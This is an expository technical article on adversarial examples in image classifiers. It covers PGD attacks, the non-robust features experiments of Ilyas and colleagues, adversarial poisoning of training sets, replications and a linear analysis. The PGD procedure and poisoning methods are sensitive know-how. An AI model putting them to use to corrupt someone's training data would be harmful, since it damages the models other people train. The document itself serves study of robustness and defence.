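# Learning from mislabelled adversarial images, and why the same images poison training under their true labels

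## Adversarial examples, poisoned training sets and non-robust features

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Engineers train it by running many labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Classifiers trained this way can be very accurate on new photographs, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that a person hardly sees the difference. They called the altered picture an adversarial example.

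A photograph of a dog can be altered so that a trained classifier labels it "cat", even though a person still plainly sees a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) shows that a second classifier trained entirely on such images, each labelled with the class the attack aimed at, learns to classify ordinary photographs reasonably well. When the images keep their true labels instead, the second classifier does badly on ordinary photographs, and in some of the experiments in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang et al., 2021) it did worse than random guessing.

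### Test sets and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function that maps an input x, a list of pixel values, to a label. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is large when the classifier assigns low probability to the label y, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small. A big enough network can achieve a small training loss by memorising its examples, so researchers measure accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures for which the classifier predicts the true label.

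Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and a separate test set. An ordinarily trained network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The perturbation δ is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to an image's pixel values, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute amount in the list, and the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared amounts. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. Fowl and colleagues mostly use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Ilyas and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The two budgets are not directly comparable, but the ℓ2 budget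 is tighter overall. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and moving every one by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The ℓ2 budget does, however, let the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

Neither norm measures how similar two images look to people. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to later research.

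Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that random noise has to be very strong to fool a typical network. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

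In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and looks for the δ within the budget that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the true label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the target class t, and looks for the δ within the budget that minimises L(θ, x + δ, t). The dog that becomes a "cat" comes from a targeted attack. The first adversarial examples were also targeted. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing, and made a network classify unrelated photographs as "ostrich".

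### How PGD finds a perturbation

No formula gives the best perturbation for a deep network, so attackers search for it using the gradient of the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the parameters and keeps the images fixed, while an attack does the reverse.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient just once. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, whichever way raises the loss:

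x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This works well as long as the loss increases roughly linearly across the whole perturbation budget. Where the loss curves, a single step can end in the wrong place, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later researchers found that the method underestimates how vulnerable networks are in the worst case.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, replaces the leap with many small steps:

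1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Take a small step of size α. In an untargeted attack the step raises the loss on the true label; in a targeted attack it lowers the loss on the target class. Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel value moves by α up or down. Under an ℓ2 budget the whole step has length α and follows the gradient.
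4. Project. If the total change now exceeds the budget, go back to the nearest picture that respects it. For ℓ∞ this means cutting each pixel's change off at ε, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking δ until its length is ε. Pixel values must also stay within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. With these settings, a pixel value that starts at 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps and the projection holds it there for the remaining three. The value can also reverse direction partway, when changes elsewhere in the picture have altered how the network responds to that pixel. This can't happen in a one-step method. Researchers who build whole training sets of adversarial examples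 can run more steps. Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 per picture, and Fowl and colleagues ran 250.

PGD is very effective against ordinary networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 95.25%. Accuracy fell to 4.49% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and to 0% under a budget of 0.5. To check whether the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but granted that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient methods do not find. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

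### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training

The attacks described so far target a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the data that somebody else will use to train a model. Fowl and colleagues call the two parties the poisoner and the victim. In their set-up, the poisoner may alter the training pictures but does not know the victim's network architecture, initial parameters or training procedure. The poisoner therefore computes gradients on a separate crafting model, trained beforehand on clean data. The victim trains the victim model from scratch on the altered pictures, and the poisoner succeeds if that model then does badly on clean pictures.

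Availability poisoning aims at a model that is bad in general. Formally, the poisoner looks for perturbations δ, one for each training picture and each within the budget, that maximise

E[L(θ(δ), x, y)]

over fresh, unaltered examples (x, y), where θ(δ) are the parameters that the victim obtains by training on the perturbed set. The difficulty is in θ(δ). It is the outcome of an entire training run, and to find out how one pixel of one training picture affects it, the poisoner would have to trace that effect through the whole run. Fowl and colleagues dropped this calculation and attacked the fixed crafting model with PGD. Their poison is simply a set of adversarial examples under their original labels.

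Backdoors serve a different purpose. The poisoner wants the model to perform normally on ordinary pictures, so that the victim notices nothing, and to fail only when an input contains a signal that the poisoner has planted. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that an attacker can plant such a weakness by poisoning as little as 0.1% of the training data. Fowl and colleagues, by contrast, perturb all of the training data in their main experiments. One use they have in mind is letting social media companies publish users' photographs in a form that is useless to anyone who scrapes them for training.

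Label flipping is a cruder way to damage a model than adversarial poisoning. The attacker leaves the images unchanged but labels some of the dogs "cat", which anyone looking through the training set can catch. An adversarial poison would pass that inspection because every label is correct and every image looks normal. A person would mistake relabelled adversarial images for large-scale label flipping, since nearly every label looks wrong, yet a classifier can learn from them.

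Adversarial training is a defence that also trains a model on adversarial examples under their true labels. The trainer recomputes the perturbations against the current model at every step, so the model has to learn to give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget around each image. With a poison, as Fowl and colleagues explain, the perturbations never change, and the victim model only has to fit those exact images.

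### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain the altered dog using a much broader notion of "feature" than the everyday one. They define it for two classes, say cat and dog, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a real number. It could measure how furry the animal is, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that no person would think of computing. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the distribution of pictures.

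- A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

The first expectation measures how well the feature agrees with the label. Because of the scaling, it lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the feature always equals the label. (If it is negative, −f is useful instead.) In the second condition, an adversary picks the worst δ separately for each picture. The adversary can always leave the picture alone, so the second expectation can never exceed the first. The third condition requires failure for every γ ≥ 0, including zero, so the worst-case expectation must be negative. This means the adversary can make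 the feature point to the wrong class on average, which is more than removing the evidence it gave.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and returns the sign. Ordinary training lowers the loss by giving weight to any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

For the dog, the shape of the muzzle would be a robust feature, since a shift of 8/255 per colour value is too small to change it. A non-robust feature might be a faint pattern over the whole picture, too weak to notice at any one pixel. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already devised a similar case that is simple enough to calculate. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. It also has d weak coordinates, each drawn at random from a normal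 distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. One weak coordinate barely predicts the label, since it has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

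By these definitions, the strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the average, once scaled to unit variance, has a usefulness of 0.03/√(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.95. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can reduce the strong coordinate's usefulness only to 0.84 and can't change its sign, so the strong coordinate is robust. The same adversary can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y and its usefulness from about 0.95 to about −0.95. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average then falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%, while one that relies on the strong coordinate is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99% has an accuracy of at most 19% under attack.

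Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average would keep a worst-case score of about 0.63 and count as robust. The definitions do not refer to human eyesight, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definitions do not exactly match the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature.

### Explanations before 2019

According to Ilyas and colleagues, most earlier work treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input space or by chance fluctuations in the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" of such low probability that a test set never contains one, but that these pockets are so densely scattered that one lies close to almost every picture, much as there are rational numbers close to every real number. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective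 on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin asked how training would produce such pockets, and proposed overfitting as the cause of adversarial examples instead. The boundary between two classes extends beyond the region where the data lie, and it can tilt until it runs very close to the data.

One of the first experiments on adversarial examples was already hard to reconcile with overfitting as their cause. If the weakness came from the accidents of one training sample, it should not carry over to a network trained on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network on each. They made perturbations against the first network and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same strength.

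Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and ε = 8/255, the change is about 96m, even though each input contributes very little. This explains why one gradient step is often enough to fool a model. The explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

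Other explanations of adversarial examples are geometric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, started from the idea that natural pictures occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pictures. Many directions lead off that surface, so a decision boundary that classifies the pictures on it correctly can still misclassify points just off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that errors can lie close by even on the surface itself. They trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a point on the inner sphere, where the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They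 proved that any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of points on this task must have errors close to most other points. The proof covers only the spheres, though, and researchers have trained fairly robust classifiers on real photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

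On most of these accounts, the change that makes a model classify the dog as a "cat" has nothing to do with cats. It moves the picture into a pocket, or across a boundary that runs too close to it. A training set of such pictures labelled "cat" would therefore consist of mislabelled dogs, and a new classifier should learn nothing from it that helps with real cats. On the linear account, the classifier might learn something useful, because the perturbation copies the signs of weights that the original model learned from real data.

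## Training on perturbed images relabelled to the attack's target class

Ilyas and colleagues built such a training set from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on it from scratch. Every training image was altered, and about nine in ten labels were wrong. The network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

### The procedure

The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Ilyas and colleagues merged 203 of them into nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They treated both collections the same way:

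1. Train a crafting model on the original pictures and labels. Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary training and a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers.
2. Take a training picture x with true label y, and choose a target class t.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD on x to lower the crafting model's loss on t. Each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.1, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
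4. Store the perturbed picture with the label t, and throw y away.
5. Repeat this for every picture in the training set.
6. Train a new network on the stored pairs, again with ordinary training and from fresh random parameters.
7. Measure the new network's accuracy on the original test pictures, unperturbed and with their true labels.

The two budgets allow similar changes to each colour value, because ImageNet pictures have far more pixels. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 moves each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, and a budget of 3 moves each value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by about 2. On CIFAR-10, five PGD steps in a straight line use up the budget, so most of the 100 steps move the picture along the edge of the budget, towards points where the crafting model is more confident in t.

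### Random and shifted targets

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the training set, which differ only in how they chose the target class t. For D_rand they drew t at random from all the classes, including the true one. For D_det they used the fixed rule t = (y + 1) mod C, where y is the true class and C is the number of classes, so each class's target is the next one in the list and the last class's target is the first. CIFAR-10's list runs aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck, so every dog image is labelled "frog" and every deer image is labelled "dog".

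Suppose the random draw for one dog picture in D_rand gives "cat". PGD alters the picture until the crafting model confidently classifies it as a cat, and the picture enters the new training set labelled "cat", with the dog's muzzle intact. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of dogs, and the random draws spread them over all ten labels, about 500 to each, so recognising a muzzle doesn't help a network predict the label. The label "cat" covers about 5,000 pictures of everything from trucks to deer, which share a perturbation towards "cat".

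In D_det every dog picture gets the target "frog", so the muzzle now predicts the label perfectly, and the perturbation predicts it too. A network could fit the training set by learning either cue or both, and only a clean test picture can show which it relies on. A network that relies on the muzzle will label a clean dog "frog", while one that relies on non-robust features will label it "dog", because the non-robust features of dogs appeared in training in the perturbed deer pictures, which were labelled "dog".

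In the two-class notation, Ilyas and colleagues wanted these expectations over the new training sets, where x is now a perturbed picture and y its new label:

- In D_rand, E[y · f(x)] is above zero if f was useful but non-robust on the original data, and about zero for every other feature.
- In D_det, E[y · f(x)] is above zero if f was useful but non-robust, and below zero if f was robustly useful. Features that were useless on the original data can take any value, since they cannot help on the test set anyway.

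The real training sets only approximate these conditions. Nobody can list a photograph's features and set them one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues had to manipulate them through a trained network.

D_rand is the simpler test of whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, but a network trained on it could also learn from robust features. A small perturbation may shift a robust feature slightly towards t, and nothing else in D_rand counteracts that shift. In D_det, any such shift has to outweigh the whole visible shape of the animal, which supports a wrong answer. D_det also tests whether a network will learn non-robust features when robust ones would work equally well in training, which D_rand can't test.

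### Accuracy on clean pictures

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. Under the pocket and boundary accounts of adversarial examples, a network trained on D_rand should have scored near these figures. One trained on D_det should have scored even lower, because a network that learned the visible shapes would systematically answer with the wrong class.

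The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret than those for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equal in size. Restricted ImageNet has nine very unequal classes, and the dog class contains 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test set has the same number of pictures from each original class, a program that always answers "dog" would score about 58%, not far below the 64.4% for D_det. But nothing in the relabelled training sets would bias a network towards "dog". In D_rand all nine labels are about equally common, and in D_det only the pictures of one other class are labelled "dog", and those make up at most about a tenth of the set.

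Ilyas and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and other training settings by trying different combinations. Researchers had also been using the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so methods might have become adapted to its particular pictures. As a safeguard, Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks again on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes. The D_rand network scored 55% and the D_det network 44%. Most networks lose a predictable amount of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and both of these scored higher than that pattern predicts.

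All the accuracies come from the last training step, although some of the networks had done better earlier in training. Researchers normally hold back part of the training data as a validation set and keep the version of the network that does best on it. Here the validation set would also consist of relabelled pictures. A network that had learned to call dogs frogs would do very well on a validation set from D_det, so a high score there would not show that it was accurate on clean pictures. Choosing a version by its accuracy on the clean test set would have used the true labels that the experiment withholds from the network.

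### What the controls rule out

Ilyas and colleagues then rebuilt both training sets with an adversarially trained crafting model and left the budget and the choice of targets as they were. They also scored the D_det networks on a shifted test set, which consists of clean test pictures whose labels have all moved by one class. On this set, an answer of "frog" for a dog counts as correct. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

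| Crafting model | D_rand, true test labels | D_det, true test labels | D_det, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Crafting the perturbations on an adversarially trained model lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2%. Such a model keeps the same prediction under most small perturbations, so PGD has few non-robust features to exploit. The drop suggests that the 63.3% didn't come from the random relabelling itself or from leaked true labels, because changing the crafting model should then have made little difference.

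That is still well above chance, so the new network did learn something from the perturbations. This is likely partly because adversarial training gives only partial robustness. Under an untargeted attack with the same budget, the adversarially trained model's accuracy on test pictures falls from 90.83% to 70.90%, so the attack can change its answer on about one picture in five. Ilyas and colleagues accept that robust features can leak into D_rand this way, and cite an outside estimate that the leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

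The 5.8% makes it hard to explain the D_det result by the same leak. An adversarially trained crafting model relies mostly on robust features, so PGD against it should change those features about as much as the budget allows. If changes of that size could outweigh the animal's visible shape, the new network should have done well on clean pictures, but it did worse than random guessing.

The 65.5% suggests that a network can still learn from the shapes in the pictures after 100 steps of PGD. When the perturbations held little that predicted the label, the network learned from the shapes and classified most dogs as frogs. This is evidence against the explanation that the new network learned non-robust features because PGD had damaged the shapes and left it nothing else to learn from.

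With the ordinary crafting model, the network gave the shifted answer on only 16.2% of test pictures and the true answer on 43.7%, so it had not mainly learned to call dogs frogs. But it had learned this to some extent, since the shifted class would have received only about 6.3% if the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Some of the excess may be ordinary confusion between similar animals. The rest suggests that the misleading shapes had an effect, which becomes important when the pictures keep their true labels.

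Fowl and colleagues later went further and removed all the cats from a relabelled training set. The only pictures labelled "cat" were then pictures of something else, perturbed towards "cat". The network could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned about from these perturbations. It failed on clean frogs, because the removed cats had been the only pictures labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs trucks, having learned this from the frog pictures, which were labelled "truck".

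### The robustified training set

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, trying to make a training set that contains only robust features. They used the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each training picture x, they took a different, randomly chosen picture and changed its pixels by gradient descent, without a small limit on the change, until it produced nearly the same numbers as x. They gave the result the label of x. Because the starting picture has nothing to do with that label, any features that the adversarially trained network ignores should be useless for predicting it. A new network trained normally on these pictures had a clean accuracy of 85.40%. Its accuracy under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 was 48.20%, compared with 4.49% for ordinary training on the original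 pictures. With a budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 21.85%, far below the adversarially trained network's 70.90%. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, clean accuracy was similar, at 87.68%, but accuracy under the smaller budget was only 0.82%. Ordinary training can therefore produce some robustness if the data lack the features that an attack exploits, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on how the network learns.

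### Replications

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on CIFAR-10. The D_rand network reached 62.0% accuracy, almost the original figure, while the D_det network reached 33.4%, about ten points less than in 2019. Both are far above chance. The lower D_det result suggests that the details of the attack or the training affect which of two competing cues the network learns.

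Crawford and colleagues also made versions of the two sets with an attack whose loss function rewards perturbations that fool the crafting model but don't change the answers of other networks, which have the same design and differ only in their random starting parameters. Training on these pictures gave 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones. So the perturbation has to contain something that other networks, and not just the crafting model, would respond to.

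Their robustified set held up less well. A network trained on it had a clean accuracy of 84.5%, which fell to 42.2% under an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% under 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues examined the successful attacks at 8/255 and concluded that most of them still exploited non-robust features. When they used this network to build another robustified set, the pictures looked more like those made with an ordinary network than like those made with an adversarially trained one. Their explanation is that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which a new network can learn instead when it trains on the pictures in the ordinary way. This weakens the claim that the robustified set cleanly separates the two kinds of feature, but it doesn't affect D_rand or D_det.

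Nearly all of this evidence comes from images of everyday objects and animals. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the D_rand procedure to five sets of medical images from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small scans and microscope pictures. They perturbed only the pictures that the crafting model had classified correctly, using 100 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. All five networks scored well above chance in balanced accuracy, which averages over the classes so that common ones do not dominate. The scores included 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Increasing the budget to 8/255 raised some scores and lowered others, but all stayed well above chance.

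Mouton and colleagues conclude that a network with such scores must be using non-robust features alone. That is a little too strong, because they used only random targets and so can't exclude a leak of robust features. They also trained other networks adversarially for comparison. On PathMNIST the adversarially trained network reached 76.08% and the ordinary network 88.55%, so the network trained on relabelled images scored lower than both.

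A third replication, in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence because it started from a ResNet-50 already trained on other photographs. Such a network already has many visual features, so it had less to learn from the relabelled pictures than a network with random parameters would have. The paper mainly studies a different kind of altered picture but includes PGD for comparison. On WaterBirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds, networks trained on relabelled PGD pictures scored about 86%, compared with 87.56% for training on the original pictures. On SpuCoAnimals, which has big dogs and small dogs, the scores were 78% to 79%, compared with 83.13%.

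### From the results to non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. Every perturbation stays within the budget, so the robust features of a perturbed picture still match its true class. The dog keeps its muzzle, and people still see a dog.
2. Robust features therefore give the new label little or no support. In D_rand they are almost uncorrelated with it, and in D_det they point to a different label.
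3. The crafting model confidently assigns the perturbed picture to t, so some of the features it uses must now match t. Since the robust features still match the true class, these must be non-robust.
4. The new network classifies clean pictures far better than chance. It must have learned this from features that match the labels both in the perturbed training set and in ordinary photographs, and only non-robust features do both.

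They conclude that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features that are useful for classifying them. Training on D_det also shows that networks learn such features even when robust ones would predict the training labels equally well. An adversarial example can therefore arise because the attack changes features that the classifier was right to use on ordinary photographs. For example, the perturbation towards "cat" contains features that photographs of real cats also have.

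The premise that robust features give no support to the new labels is only approximately true of D_rand, so the argument is safer when it rests on D_det. The inference from the crafting model's output to features of the data is more doubtful, since a network can classify a picture as "cat" because of a quirk in its own parameters. The special attack of Crawford and colleagues appears to find such quirks, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes. Their conclusion is about what standard PGD typically does, and their evidence is the new network's accuracy on clean pictures. If the perturbations had consisted only of quirks, the new network would have learned nothing from them that helped it recognise real cats.

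That accuracy also addresses a gap in their definitions. Suppose a feature adds the evidence from the muzzle to the evidence from a meaningless pattern that an attacker can easily flip. The muzzle makes the sum predict the label on ordinary pictures, and a small perturbation to the pattern can reverse it. The feature therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although the part an attacker can change does not help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such features, but point out that the experiment rules them out as an explanation. If they were the explanation, PGD would change the meaningless pattern, the new network would learn that pattern, and the pattern would predict nothing on clean photographs.

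Some mathematical work supports the idea that perturbations can carry this much information. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) analyses a network with one hidden layer and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a new network to generalise. The analysis assumes that the training examples are all at right angles to one another, which is not true of real photographs.

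Ilyas and colleagues say that non-robust features "suffice", a generous word by which they mean that the new network does much better than chance. On CIFAR-10 it still makes more than seven times as many errors as a network trained on the original pictures. But the 63.3% accuracy probably understates what non-robust features could contribute, because the training pictures differ from the test pictures and, as Crawford and colleagues note, the perturbations may not use a wide enough range of features.

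*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation of the same result, in which the perturbation need not contain any features of cats. Like Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's model, it starts from a thin surface of natural images, and it adds that the decision boundary runs very close to this surface. If we call one side of the surface "up", the boundary between cats and guacamole passes a small distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images, so everything above the boundary counts as a cat. The attack moves a cat image down by 2ε to turn it into "guacamole", and a guacamole image up by 2ε to turn it into a "cat".

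The new network trains only on the moved pictures. Its boundary has to pass above the former cats, now labelled "guacamole", and below the former guacamoles, now labelled "cat". If it again keeps a distance of ε from them, it ends up exactly where the old boundary was. Clean cats lie above it, so the new network labels them correctly. On this account, good accuracy on clean pictures shows only that the new network has recovered the old boundary. The explanation of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts that the new network will recognise real cats, so the accuracy figures for D_rand and D_det aren't enough by themselves to tell the two explanations apart.

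## How a small perturbation can teach the target class

The perturbations in these training sets are tiny compared with the pictures. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, while a typical picture has a length of about 14, measured from the average colour. A network trained on D_rand can still learn from the perturbations because training adds up evidence over thousands of pictures. With random labels, the visible contents pull the network's weights in different directions and their effects mostly cancel, while the perturbations all pull the same way.

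### The sum for a linear classifier

Take two classes, cat (+1) and dog (−1), and a linear crafting model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, and whose answer is the sign of that score. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the change that raises this score most points straight along w, and the change that lowers it most points the opposite way. If the attacker draws a random target t = ±1 for each picture, the perturbation is

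δ = ε · t · u, where u = w/‖w‖.

Every picture receives the same perturbation, apart from the sign.

Let the victim model be linear too, with weights that start at zero. The simplest training loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is minus the average of label times score. Under this loss, each training picture pushes the weights in the direction of label times picture, so after training on n perturbed pictures the weights are proportional to

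Σ tᵢ(xᵢ + ε tᵢ u) = Σ tᵢxᵢ + nεu.

The target tᵢ appears twice in the perturbation's contribution, once from the attack and once from the label. Since tᵢ² is always 1, the contribution has the same sign for both targets. If a picture's target is "cat", the attacker adds εu to the picture, and training adds the picture to the victim model's weights. If the target is "dog", the attacker subtracts εu and training subtracts the picture, so εu is still added to the weights.

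The first sum on the right consists of n pictures with random signs. It grows like a random walk, to a length of about √n · ‖x‖. The second part has a length of exactly nε. The ratio of the perturbations' part to the pictures' part is therefore

ε√n / ‖x‖.

The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each picture has 3,072 of them, so ‖x‖ is about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14. With ε = 0.5 and 500 pictures, the random part has a length of about 313 and the perturbations' part has a length of 250, which is 0.8 times as long. The two lengths are equal at 784 pictures. With all 50,000 pictures, the random part has a length of about 3,100 and the perturbations' part has a length of about 25,000, which is 8 times as long.

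For a clean test picture z, the victim model's score is proportional to

Σ tᵢ(xᵢ·z) + nε(u·z).

The second term always has the same sign as the crafting model's prediction for z. Once this term dominates, the victim model makes the same prediction, including where the crafting model is wrong.

The ratio of 8 is optimistic for real photographs. It compares the lengths of two vectors, which is a fair measure of their effect on z only if the pictures point in unrelated directions. Photographs share broad patterns of light and dark, so xᵢ·z is often large and the first term fluctuates more than the lengths suggest. The simplification also leaves out most of what makes a deep network different. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so no single w describes the attack. Practical loss functions give less weight to examples the network already fits, and a large network can memorise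 the random labels of individual pictures.

The calculation also depends on random targets. Suppose the attacker always picks the other class, t = −y, which is the two-class version of D_det. The pictures' part is then −Σ yᵢxᵢ. Its terms no longer cancel, and its length is n times half the distance between the average cat and the average dog. The pictures' part and the perturbations' part now both grow in proportion to n, so adding pictures does not increase the perturbations' share of the sum. The linear sum can explain why networks learn from D_rand, but not why they also learn from D_det.

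### Networks trained on nearly orthogonal pictures

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) gives some reason to expect the linear calculation to hold locally in simple networks. It proves that most two-layer networks with random weights behave almost linearly over large regions of the input space. The victim model's weights come from training, so the proof does not cover it.

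In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki analysed trained networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, keeps it if it is positive and multiplies it by a constant γ between 0 and 1 if it is negative. There are two classes, and training changes only the hidden layer, in infinitely small steps for an unlimited time. The most restrictive assumption is that the N training pictures are almost at right angles to one another. If all have length R, no two may have an inner product larger than γ³R²/(3N).

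Under these conditions the network's decision has a simple form, which Frei and colleagues had derived in 2023. The network assigns a picture z to a class by the sign of

Σ λₖ yₖ (xₖ·z),

where the λₖ are positive weights. Each training picture in effect votes for its own true label, and its vote counts for more if it resembles z. This is a linear classifier with w = Σ λₖyₖxₖ, so the perturbation is

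δ = ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖.

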